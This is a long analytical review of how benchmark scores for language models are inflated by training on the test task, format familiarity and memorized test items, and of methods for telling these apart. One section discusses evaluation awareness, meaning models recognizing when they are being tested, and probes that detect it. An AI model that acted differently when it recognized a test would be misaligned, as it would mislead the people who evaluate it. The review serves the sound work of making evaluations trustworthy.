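Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, a practice the organizers never banned. Outsiders can rarely find out what data a model was trained on, so a ban would mostly penalize developers who follow it. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it, an approach later papers call *train-before-test*.

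Giving all the models equal practice can change which ones rank highest. On MMLU, the 56 models moved an average of 4.8 places after this adjustment, and one moved 16. On GSM8K, the average was 7.7 places and the maximum 21. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute since November 2023. After the adjustment, this improvement was about a sixth of its former size.

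The adjusted score measures how well a model does after fine-tuning on practice data, which is useful for base models because developers usually train them further before release. Someone who plans to use a finished model as it is has more reason to look at the unadjusted score. The method also takes a lot of compute, since fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, compared with about 400 for the evaluations. Many benchmarks also have no suitable practice data.

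### Practising on the benchmark's own questions

The choice of practice data can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned copies of the same small mathematics model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four public collections. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection used. An evaluator who gives all models equal practice must therefore still choose the practice data, and that choice may favour some models.

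Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The procedure has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly attempts a single problem with a known answer, with 32 attempts at a time, and correct attempts earn a reward. This teaches it what kind of reply the test expects.
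2. The model attempts the benchmark's own questions, again 32 times each, without access to the correct answers. The most common answer to each question serves as the correct one, and attempts that agree with it earn a reward.

The evaluator then tests the model on the benchmark in the usual way.

Training can fail without the first stage. When Wang and Heckel skipped it for Qwen2.5-1.5B on a test that asks for diagnoses from patient records, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies and scored 25%. This happened because the second stage rewards any answer the model gives consistently, right or wrong.

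They applied the full procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on mathematical text, and to variants that different research groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the variants led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the procedure, the gap almost vanished, and the base model overtook several variants. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept its lead, so the procedure does not make all models equal.

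A Llama base model and its fine-tuned variant, Oat-Zero-3B, showed a similar pattern (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, after the procedure | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Lead of the variant | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The base model scored 0.6% but reached 40.5% after brief practice, which suggests that it could already solve many of the problems but did not give its answers in a form the evaluator could use. The before and after scores are not directly comparable, though, because the published ones come from the original papers, which used their own prompts and settings. This difference may be why Oat-Zero-3B appears to get worse on both tests after extra training.

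Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. The second stage could also explain gains because it makes a model more consistent. Suppose a model answers the egg-packing problem correctly in 14 of 32 attempts and spreads the other 18 over many different wrong answers. The correct answer is the most common one, so training reinforces it, and the model's score can rise from 44% to nearly 100%. The base model may have caught up partly because its answers varied more to begin with. Greater consistency differs from learning a format, though whether it counts as better reasoning is debatable.

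Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, because models that went through the second stage on only half of MATH500 had nearly the same accuracy on both halves. This result can't separate format skill from mathematical skill, since either would carry over to new problems.

The procedure also made model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Across a mixed group of models, the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The two tests require similar mathematics in different formats, so differences in format skill may have caused much of the original disagreement. For one small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. The procedure works badly for tasks such as writing code, where two correct solutions rarely match and the most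 common answer therefore means little.

### Benchmark layout inside the model

If practice teaches a model how to handle benchmark-style prompts, the model must in some way detect that style. Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, provides some indirect evidence that models can do this. Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. They treat the probe's success as a sign that the model can recognize tests.

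In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) suspected that such probes respond mainly to layout. She trained one in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K from user requests of similar length. She had another language model rewrite the user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She also tested opening lines from MuTual, a conversation benchmark, which look like chat but come from a test. She trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt so that layout no longer indicated the correct label.

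| Prompts | Classified as a test by the usual probe | Classified as a test by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversation openings from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified almost every request in benchmark layout as a test and missed every conversational test prompt. Formal tone did not have the same effect as layout, since the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when they were rewritten in academic language without a benchmark layout. Devbunova takes the second probe's success to mean that a probe can learn to distinguish testing from ordinary use once layout is no longer a clue. But all the conversational test prompts came from MuTual, and a single model wrote all the requests in benchmark layout, so the second probe could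 also have learned to recognize MuTual's dialogues and that model's style.

Devbunova found that benchmark layout leaves a clear trace inside the model, separate from the purpose of the prompt. This matters for format tuning because a model could learn to respond differently to that trace. However, she measured probe outputs, not accuracy on any test, and studied only one model. Any language model probably processes a lettered list differently from a chat message, so the trace is not evidence that Meta trained Llama on benchmark formats.

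### Practice in one response format

Training can also favour one answer format over another. In *ReactionBench*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how strongly people in videos react at certain moments. In the joint format, a model is given the whole video and rates all the moments in one reply. In the independent format, it is given and rates one moment at a time. The score is the average correlation between the model's ranking of the moments and human raters' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement.

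Training Qwen3.5-9B only on the joint format raised its joint score by 0.121 and lowered its independent score by 0.042. The gain is barely significant, and the loss could easily be due to chance (its 95% interval runs from −0.143 to +0.062). Training only on the independent format raised the independent score by 0.119 and the joint score by 0.081, though the joint gain was not significant. Training on one format therefore does not always lower the score on another.

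A second task in the same benchmark gives a clearer example of a gain in format skill. The model had to match a reaction to one of four video clips and reply with a letter. Training on this task raised accuracy from 30.4% to 41.1%, or from 34 to 46 correct answers out of 112. Before training, the evaluator's program could not read an answer in 17 of the replies, and 11 of the 12 additional correct answers came from those 17 questions.

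## How memorized questions respond to new layouts and new wording

A drop in score under a new layout distinguishes format tuning from memorization only if models can still recall memorized answers when the layout changes. If recall depends on the layout in which a question appeared in training, memorization also produces a drop, and either cause could explain it. Researchers can test this only with models whose training data they know completely.

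### Test questions planted in the training data

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built such models. They trained language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They also trained a counterpart to each model in the same way, but with extra texts planted in its data. These texts included questions from MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and PopQA, a test of short factual questions without answer options.

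For most of these tests, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Questions planted 256 times are therefore no easier on average than those left out, so a difference in accuracy between the groups points to exposure. The researchers also searched the web text for copies of the planted material and removed either the copy or the planted text, so the counts are accurate.

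When the format stayed the same, the models memorized the planted texts readily. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single appearance raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer repetitions than the smaller ones. Memorization was weaker in models trained on more text. It also faded once the planted texts stopped appearing, and when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, it was gone by the end.

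WinoGrande provides the test of format, because Wei and colleagues planted some of its questions in one format and some in another. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. An invented example might look roughly like this in the two formats:

```
Infill:
The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the jug was too tall.

Multiple choice:
The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the _ was too tall.
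What does the blank refer to?
A. jug
B. cupboard
Answer: A
```

In the infill format, the evaluator puts each candidate into the blank and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. The multiple-choice format uses symbol scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer labels, such as "A" and "B".

The memory did not transfer between formats. Models did worse on planted questions tested in the other format than on questions they had never seen. When Wei and colleagues planted questions as multiple choice and tested them as infill, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose.

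The failure in the opposite direction, from infill to multiple choice, is harder to interpret. Without planted texts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 53.9% on MMLU, but the other three scored between 25% and 28%, close to guessing. A model that can't connect letters with options will fail a lettered question whatever it has memorized. Inability to handle the format does not explain the drop from multiple choice to infill, since even the weakest of the four models scored 58% on WinoGrande's infill format, where guessing gives 50%.

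Every WinoGrande question also has a twin that differs slightly and has the opposite answer. The twin of the jug sentence would end "because the _ was too small", which makes the answer the cupboard. Wei and colleagues planted only one question from each pair and tested models on the other. The models did worse on these twins than on unseen questions. The result fits a model that has learned to answer "jug" for any sentence that starts this way. A model that had learned something about jugs and cupboards from the planted sentence should have done better on the twin.

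Wei and colleagues trained two further models on reworded MMLU questions, using a different rewording for each repetition, and tested them on the originals. Both scored at chance. Models of this kind score near chance on MMLU anyway, so the result shows only that training on the rewordings did not help.

The same two models had also trained on reworded biographies of invented people, and this memory did carry over to the original wording. Given the rest of a biography in its original wording, the larger model picked the missing fact from a list of candidates 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on the original text. Given only the person's name, it did better than that model on the biographies repeated most often. So a model trained on many wordings of a fact can recall it in a new wording. A biography states the fact in a sentence, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice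 question depends on the options around it, which may be why the MMLU answers did not transfer.

Training on questions similar to a test question can also raise the score. Many questions in ELLie, a test about sentences with omitted words, share a first sentence. Models trained without planted texts scored near zero on ELLie, while models trained with them scored above 50% even on questions that Wei and colleagues had left out. They attribute this to the shared sentences, which also appeared in the training data as part of similar questions. An "unseen" question is therefore a fair control only if nothing very similar was planted.

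The WinoGrande results mean that memorized questions can cause a score drop when the format changes, even if the model has not simply stored the answer letters. They also weaken one piece of evidence from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Newer models led on lettered MMLU but had no clear lead under cloze scoring, and memorized questions could explain this if memory is tied to the lettered layout. The similar lead on lettered HellaSwag still points to practice with the lettered format, because that test rarely appears with letters.

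These conclusions rest on one benchmark in two formats and on models far smaller than current commercial ones. The experiment also tested only a drastic format change, from multiple choice to infill, and not milder ones such as a new delimiter.

### Memory for the order of a file

Another test for memorized benchmarks ignores accuracy and looks at the order of the questions in the published file. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (2024), Oren, Meister and colleagues start from the observation that this order is usually arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. The test works as follows:

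1. Join the questions in their published order into one text and compute the logarithm of its probability under the model.
2. Do the same for many random orders of the same questions.
3. Count how many random orders are at least as probable as the published one.

If none of 99 random orders matches the published order, the chance of such a result without exposure is 1 in 100. Because a whole benchmark is often too long for a model to read at once, Oren and colleagues also cut the file into blocks and compute for each block

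difference = ln P(published order) − average of ln P(random orders)

They then test whether the average difference is above zero. In experiments with planted test sets, the method worked on a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and on sets of 1,000 examples that had appeared only a few times. When they applied it to five public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

The test detects memory of one serialization of the benchmark, meaning its questions written out as a single text in a particular order. It works only if the model has learned that order, which requires the questions to have appeared next to each other in training. If a quiz site gives each question its own page, or a developer shuffles the questions before training, the model can memorize every answer without learning the order.

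Wei and colleagues planted each question alone between unrelated documents in the training data, with at most one in each stretch of 2,048 tokens. The order test should therefore find nothing in their models, even for questions that appeared 256 times in training.

A positive result is strong evidence that the model was trained on the file. Format tuning can't explain it, because practice on other lettered questions wouldn't teach a model whether the atmosphere question comes before or after a question about tides. But the test doesn't show that exposure to the file raised the model's score.

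### Answering without the question

An evaluator can also delete the question and leave only the options. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, gave 17 openly available base models the options from six benchmarks and asked them to pick the "correct" one. Many did far better than chance. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question, against 89.2% with the full question, and Qwen2-72B scored over 50% on four of the six benchmarks.

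Cao and colleagues attribute this mainly to contamination. To test the idea, they took 30 MMLU subjects and split them at random into two groups of 15. They trained Llama-2-7B on the test questions from one group and left the other as a control group. They did the same with Llama-3-8B and CMMLU, a Chinese test similar to MMLU. Accuracy with only the options visible was:

| Test and model | Subjects used in training: before | After | Control subjects: before | After |
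|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | 30.8% | 63.1% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| CMMLU, Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 62.9% | 32.0% | 34.4% |

On MMLU, accuracy rose by 32.3 points in the subjects used for training and by 8.8 points in the control subjects. The model had not seen the control questions, so it must have learned something more general, such as what correct options tend to look like. Subtracting the control gain leaves 23.5 points that come from the particular subjects and questions in the training data. On CMMLU, the same subtraction leaves 27.2 points. Because of the control group, this is the clearest evidence that a memorized item can still raise the score when most of its text is missing.

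Reordering the options barely changed the accuracy of the 17 original models. On ARC-Challenge, their average accuracy when the question was withheld was 38.4% before reordering and 38.2% after. If these scores do come from memory, the models must have stored the text of the correct option and not just its letter.

Cao and colleagues used this stability to build a detector for contaminated questions. It shows the model the options without the question, in four shuffled orders, and flags an item if the model picks the correct option at least a set number of times. They tested it on a copy of Llama-2-7B that they had trained on 5,000 HellaSwag questions. With a threshold of three out of four, it flagged 77% of these questions, compared with the 5% it would flag if the model guessed at random.

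This trial is weaker, though, because its clean questions came from MMLU. HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written, so a model trained on thousands of its items may learn to recognize the human-written ending in items it has never seen. Clean HellaSwag questions would have shown how much of the 77% was due to memorization. Judging by the precision and recall that Cao and colleagues report, the detector also flagged about a quarter of the clean questions at their recommended threshold of two.

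It is also uncertain whether contamination explains the original models' scores. The training experiments show that it can produce such scores, but a capable model may be able to guess the question from the options. If the options are four gases including argon, for example, the question is probably about air, and nitrogen is a sensible choice. When Cao and colleagues replaced the three wrong options with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU without the question fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They take this as a sign that the model had memorized the original combinations, but replacing the wrong options also removes clues to what the question was.

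### Four studies that reword the question

Most tests for memorized questions reword the question but keep the answer options. The usual argument is that a model that understands the question will still answer it correctly, while a model that recognizes the original wording may not. Because rewording leaves the surface format unchanged, a drop in accuracy is not in itself evidence of format tuning.

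Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, applied this idea to all of MMLU with a method they call C-BOD. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, ran a smaller test on ARC's science questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, included a rewording test in an audit of MMLU. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave each problem about 20 rewordings and looked for changes in both directions. In all four studies, language models wrote the new versions.

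| Study | Questions and models | Check that the meaning stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Inger and colleagues | all of MMLU; 32 models | similarity scores, a second model, and people for about 20% of the questions | average relative drop of 2.15% in 27 open models |
| Navarro Carranza | 599 ARC questions; 2 models | automatic checks of length and of difference from the original | drops of 6 to 10 points |
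| Reddy M and Karmakar | 100 MMLU questions; 6 models | none reported | average drops of 5.1 points (paraphrase) and 7.0 points (indirect reference) |
| Thakur and colleagues | 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard; 8 models | a second model | average span of 74.7 points between best and worst case |

Cohen-Inger and colleagues report an average drop of 2.75% in their summary, but this covers only the open models with statistically significant drops. The figure is also relative to the original score. For example, GPT-4o fell from 83.88% to 81.46%, a drop of 2.42 points, or 2.9% of its original score. Across all 27 open models, the average loss was about 200 of the 14,079 questions, or 1.4 points.

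To decide whether a drop was significant, they counted b, the questions a model answered correctly only in the original wording, and c, those it answered correctly only in the new wording. They then computed

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With so many questions, even small drops are easily significant. If 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 800 from wrong to right, χ² is 22, although accuracy falls by only 1.4 points. Cohen-Inger and colleagues found significant drops in 22 of the 27 open models when Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded the questions, in 20 when DeepSeek did, and in all five OpenAI models they tested. The paired test and large sample rule out chance as the explanation for most of these drops.

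Thakur and colleagues report an average gap of 74.7 points between best-case and worst-case accuracy across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, not a drop from accuracy on the original problems. They count a problem as correct in the worst case only if the model answers the original and every rewording correctly, and in the best case if it answers at least one version correctly. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best case.

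Such a gap can be large even if rewording does not change the average score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any version of a problem correctly, independently of the other versions, so its expected score is 90% on every wording. With an original and 20 rewordings, it gets all 21 right on about 11% of problems (0.9²¹) and at least one right on practically all of them, a gap of about 89 percentage points.

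The same arithmetic applies to their finding that strong models lose more answers than they gain. In the imaginary case, the model answers 79% of problems correctly in the original wording and incorrectly in some rewording, while the reverse happens for only 10%. A model that starts with a high score has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct, so the pattern doesn't show that strong models depend more on familiar wording.

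### The small audit of MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of each question. One was an ordinary paraphrase. The other used an indirect reference, describing the main subject instead of naming it. The atmosphere question might become "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of the planet that the Moon orbits?" Accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference |
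|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |

With about 100 questions, many of these changes could be due to chance. If a quarter of a model's answers switched between right and wrong, its score would typically rise or fall by about five points by chance. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost 13 to 15 points, which is more than that, but most of the other changes are not larger.

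GPT-4o improved by 8.9 points on paraphrases it had written itself. The gain may be due to chance, or GPT-4o may do better on questions in its own phrasing. Navarro Carranza avoided the second possibility by having each model answer questions that the other had reworded.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing, which is implausible for a strong reasoning model. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to "distributed memorization", meaning that the model has stored the ideas in the questions without their exact words. They cite another of their tests, in which models had to restore one missing word in each of 513 questions. DeepSeek-R1 never restored the exact word, while the other five models did so 50% to 62% of the time. But a missing word is often easy to guess from the sentence around it, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the evaluator's program failed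 to read the model's replies, which would also explain the low accuracy on the original questions.

The audit also links the drops to contamination by subject, but it does not prove that contamination and sensitivity to wording are related. Law and ethics lost the most under indirect reference, at 19.8 points each, and Reddy M and Karmakar describe both as heavily contaminated, based on a web search for nine questions per subject. The contamination figures they cite are for accounting, philosophy and moral disputes, not for the law and moral-scenario questions they reworded. The drops also average 11.5 points by subject but 7.0 by model, although both sets of figures should summarize the same answers.

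### From a lower score to a memorized question

A rewording can lower the score by making the question harder. An indirect reference does this by design, because the model must first work out that the Moon orbits the Earth. A person who had never seen MMLU would also find the new version slightly harder, so the added difficulty can explain part of the 7.0-point drop without memorization.

Ordinary paraphrases can go wrong as well, and a few bad ones are enough to produce drops as small as those in Cohen-Inger and colleagues' study. Suppose that rewording makes a share d of the questions unanswerable, so that models can only guess among four options. A model with original accuracy a then loses

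drop = d × (a − 0.25)

For GPT-4o, a drop of 2.42 points requires d = 4.1%. For the five OpenAI models, the required share ranges from 3.4% to 5.2%. The formula also predicts that better models lose more, a pattern that Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret as deeper reliance on the benchmark's phrasing. A model that was already guessing, such as Llama-1B with 28.1%, loses almost no accuracy when a question is spoiled.

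The checks by Cohen-Inger and colleagues make this less likely but don't rule it out. A second model examined every rewording and found errors or insufficient similarity in 1% to 2%, which the researchers corrected. People then reviewed the doubtful cases. Yet one of the six examples the paper gives of a model failing is a faulty rewording. The original mathematics question divides seven by the reciprocal of an integer, and the new version divides seven by the integer itself. This changes the equation from 7y = 4 to 7/y = 4, so the model was answering a different problem. In another example, a law question that asked what verdict a defendant would receive became a question about the "most probable outcome", which the researchers call more open-ended.

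Navarro Carranza's checks were weaker. They required a rewording to be long enough and to differ from the original, but not to keep its meaning, and he found some that added or lost information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 6 to 7 points in his study, but only 1.8 on MMLU with Claude's rewordings. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it is consistent with careless rewording causing part of the larger drops.

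Thakur and colleagues had a language model reject any rewording that no longer led to the same answer, and they repeated the study with different models writing, checking and grading. The ranking of the eight models by fragility hardly changed, so these safeguards are sufficient for comparing models. The size of the effect is less certain, because the share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one version was 45.9% in the main setup and between 34.0% and 36.2% in the others. No people checked the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that all the checking models may miss the same errors.

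Their most damaging type of rewording, which breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions, suggests such a blind spot. It turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the shortened example they print, the original problem includes the fact that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, but the new version replaces this with a question about how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information, which was correct unless the omitted part of the example supplies the number.

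In the same study, adding blank space to a problem without changing any words turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. The models ran without random sampling, so this was not ordinary variation between runs. Any edit seems to change some answers, so a rewording must exceed this baseline before its wording can explain the errors. Retelling the problem as a story exceeded it, turning 27.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. The eight models also largely agreed on which types of rewording were most harmful. This suggests that the new versions themselves introduced difficulties, since differences in what each model had memorized would tend to produce disagreement.

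### The missing control

These four studies lack a set of questions that the models cannot have seen. If rewording such questions in the same way lowers the score as much as it does on the old questions, memory is not the cause. Only a larger drop on the old questions would point towards memorization. ConStat, a statistical test for contamination, makes a related comparison by using reference models to estimate how large a gap to expect.

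Cohen-Inger and colleagues come close to such a control with GPQA, a graduate-level science test they chose partly because they considered contamination less likely there. They report similar trends on it. If GPQA is less contaminated than MMLU, similar drops on both tests are evidence against memorization as the main cause. But GPQA had been available for some time before the study, so its questions were not new.

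A substitution test from 2025 did include private questions. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. In the atmosphere item, option B would change from "nitrogen" to the new phrase. A model that has memorized "nitrogen" would no longer find it in the list and would have to reject the three other gases. A model that has memorized the letter B could still answer correctly if the new option stayed in the same position.

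The average loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access 2024, a private collection of Spanish university entrance questions. Since the models are unlikely to have memorized the private set, most of the loss must come from the difficulty of the new task. Ruling out every alternative is harder than recognizing a correct answer, and the substitution changes the item itself, not just its presentation. The larger loss on MMLU is consistent with some memorization, but the difference is only 7 percentage points, and the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

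## Separating format tuning from memorization by crossing questions with formats

The rewording studies changed only old questions, so they could not tell a loss of memorized answers from added difficulty. An evaluator can fix this by making the same change to new questions. That takes a published benchmark, a replica set, and two runs of each, one in the native format and one in an altered format. The four accuracies give two format drops and two replica gaps:

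| | Native format | Altered format | Format drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old items | a | b | a − b |
| New items | c | d | c − d |
| Replica gap | a − c | b − d | |

The two drops and the two gaps are linked:

(a − b) − (c − d) = a − b − c + d = (a − c) − (b − d)

The drop on old items minus the drop on new items therefore equals the gap in the native format minus the gap in the altered one. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction.

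Most of the effects discussed so far cancel out of this difference. If a new layout confuses the model equally on old and new questions, both drops rise by the same amount. Both gaps rise if the new questions are somewhat harder, or if the model has memory that works in any layout. This leaves item memory tied to the presentation, which helps the model only on old items in the native format. One example is a memorized letter "B", which is useless once nitrogen moves to another position. Another is memory of the planted WinoGrande questions in *Hubble*, which models could not use in the other format.

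### Three invented models

These three models are illustrations. All of them score 80% on the published benchmark.

| | Format effect, little item memory | Memory tied to the format | Memory that survives reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old items, native format | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Old items, altered format | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| New items, native format | 79 | 72 | 72 |
| New items, altered format | 71 | 71 | 71 |
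| Format drop, old items | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Format drop, new items | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Replica gap, native format | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Replica gap, altered format | 1 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 |
| Interaction | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An evaluator who only reformatted the old questions would see drops of 8, 7 and 1 points for the left, middle and right models, and might treat the first two alike. If the evaluator instead used only a replica set in the native format, the gaps would be 1, 8 and 8 points, and the middle model would look like the one on the right.

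When the layout changes, the left model loses 8 points on questions it cannot have seen, so memorized items can't be the cause. Its gap between old and new questions is only one point, which suggests it memorized little. For the middle model, that gap shrinks from eight points to two when the layout changes. The remaining two points could come from memorization that doesn't depend on the layout, a small difference in difficulty, or chance.

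The right-hand model keeps its 8-point lead on old questions in both formats. It may have stored the text of the answers, as the models that Cao and colleagues trained on MMLU subjects seem to have done. But a model with no memorized items would produce the same four numbers if the new questions were 8 points harder. An interaction of zero cannot separate the two cases, so the conclusion depends on how closely the new questions match the old ones in difficulty.

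The interaction depends less on difficulty, but still depends on it somewhat. Suppose a new layout makes 15% of four-option questions unanswerable, so the model has to guess on them. A model with 80% accuracy on one set of questions and 72% on the other then loses 0.15 × (80 − 25) = 8.3 points on the first and 7.1 on the second. The interaction is 1.2 points although the model has memorized nothing. An interaction of about a point is therefore weak evidence when the two sets differ in difficulty.

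The replica also has to copy the features that the format change disturbs. Some questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. If the new questions list such options in random order, shuffling may reduce accuracy more on the old items than on the new ones, and the result will look like memorization tied to the format.

Writing a fresh set of matched questions is expensive. Braun points out that MMLU's questions came from many independent sources, so some subjects may be contaminated and others not, and each subject would need its own set.

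### How precise the comparison is

The standard error of a result is the typical size of its chance variation, and researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error before they take it seriously. For a replica gap with n questions in each set, it is

√{ [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n }

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on the two sets. With 1,000 questions per set and accuracies of 80% and 79%, this gives 1.8 points. The left model's gap of 1 point is therefore compatible with a true gap of zero or of four points.

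A format drop is more precise, because both runs use the same questions and most answers are right both times or wrong both times. Only the answers that change matter. If a share l of all answers goes from right to wrong and a share g goes from wrong to right, the standard error is

√{ [l + g − (l − g)²] / n }

If the model loses 10% of the answers and gains 2%, its score drops 8 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If it loses 20% and gains 12%, the drop is still 8 points, but the standard error is 1.8.

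The interaction's standard error is the square root of the sum of the two drops' squared standard errors. The left model, with 10% lost and 2% gained on each set, has an interaction of 0 with a standard error of 1.5 points, so an effect of up to three points from memory tied to the format could go unnoticed. If the middle model lost 9% and gained 2% on the old items, and lost 3% and gained 2% on the new ones, its interaction of 6 points would have a standard error of 1.2 points and would be very unlikely to be chance.

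This requires a record of which questions the model got right in each run. With only the four percentages, an evaluator must treat them as independent, which raises the middle model's standard error to 2.8 points and makes the same 6 points only just convincing. Even with this record, detecting a two-point interaction four times out of five would take about 4,500 questions in each set, assuming changes like the left model's.

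These figures account for chance in which questions were chosen, but not in which format was chosen. A different altered format might have lowered the left model's score by 3 points or by 15, so it is better to test several altered formats and report the result for each.

### Adding reference models

The four scores cannot show whether the left model's 8-point loss comes from format tuning or from general format sensitivity. Either one lowers accuracy on both old and new questions, so collecting more questions doesn't help distinguish them.

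If a reference model falls by only 2 points on the new items, the left model's drop is 6 points larger, and tuning becomes a reasonable explanation. But a single reference model may have its own peculiarities. Yi-6b lost more than Mistral-7b when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols, but less when they used common symbols.

Comparing against zero instead of a reference model can also hide a problem. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes a test that altered the answer options of several benchmarks and compared each model's score before and after. The altered versions turned out to be easier for clean models. In one comparison the clean model gained 13.6 points, while models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated gained between 0.3 and 5.9. None of those scores fell, so an evaluator looking for a drop would have cleared every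 contaminated model. (New options change the item as well as its presentation, so this was not purely a test of format.)

Suitable reference models are hard to find. A model trained before a benchmark came out cannot have seen it, but is usually weaker than the model under suspicion. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) warns that grouping models by training date therefore mixes up exposure and capability, since newer models tend to have more of both. It instead compares the original and a paraphrased wording of each item within the same model, then combines the results across models to find the affected items. This method needs no unexposed group, but it assumes that a model with the relevant skill does equally well on both wordings, which is doubtful because paraphrases can introduce errors or extra steps. Paraphrased new items in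 the two-by-two design would test that assumption.

The closest reference for a model is often an earlier copy of itself, from before the training that may have tuned it, which developers have but outsiders usually don't. Another approach is to fine-tune all the models equally before comparing them, to try to remove differences in how much practice they have had.

### The native format's rank among many

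An evaluator can also look for tuning by running one model in many formats:

1. Before testing, draw up a list of plausible alternatives to the native format, such as 19 combinations of common labels, delimiters and cues.
2. Run the same new items in all 20 formats.
3. Rank the native format by accuracy.

If the native format were one of 20 interchangeable layouts, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. In general, the chance of a rank at least as good as the one observed is the rank divided by the number of formats. The items should be new because a model that had memorized old items in their native format could also score highest in that format.

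The reasoning is the same as in the question-order test by Oren, Meister and colleagues, but that test works because the order of questions in a file is usually arbitrary, whereas a benchmark's format is designed to be clear. Its designer perhaps tried several layouts and kept the one that gave the fewest unreadable answers. MMLU puts each option on its own line, labels the options with the letters found in most exams, and ends with a plain "Answer:". A model that has never practised on MMLU may still do best with that layout, because it resembles a great deal of ordinary text and makes the parts of the question easy to tell apart.

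The size of the advantage is more useful than the rank, provided that one measures it for reference models too. Here are three more invented models, each tested on new items in the native format and 19 others:

| Model | Native format | Mean of the 19 others | Native format's rank | Native-format advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 79 | 71 | 1 | 8 |
| Reference model X | 77 | 73 | 1 | 4 |
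| Reference model Y | 76 | 73 | 1 | 3 |

The native format ranks first for all three models, so rank alone doesn't distinguish them. An advantage of 3 or 4 points seems to be normal for this layout, so only the remaining 4 or 5 points of the suspected model's advantage need an explanation such as tuning.

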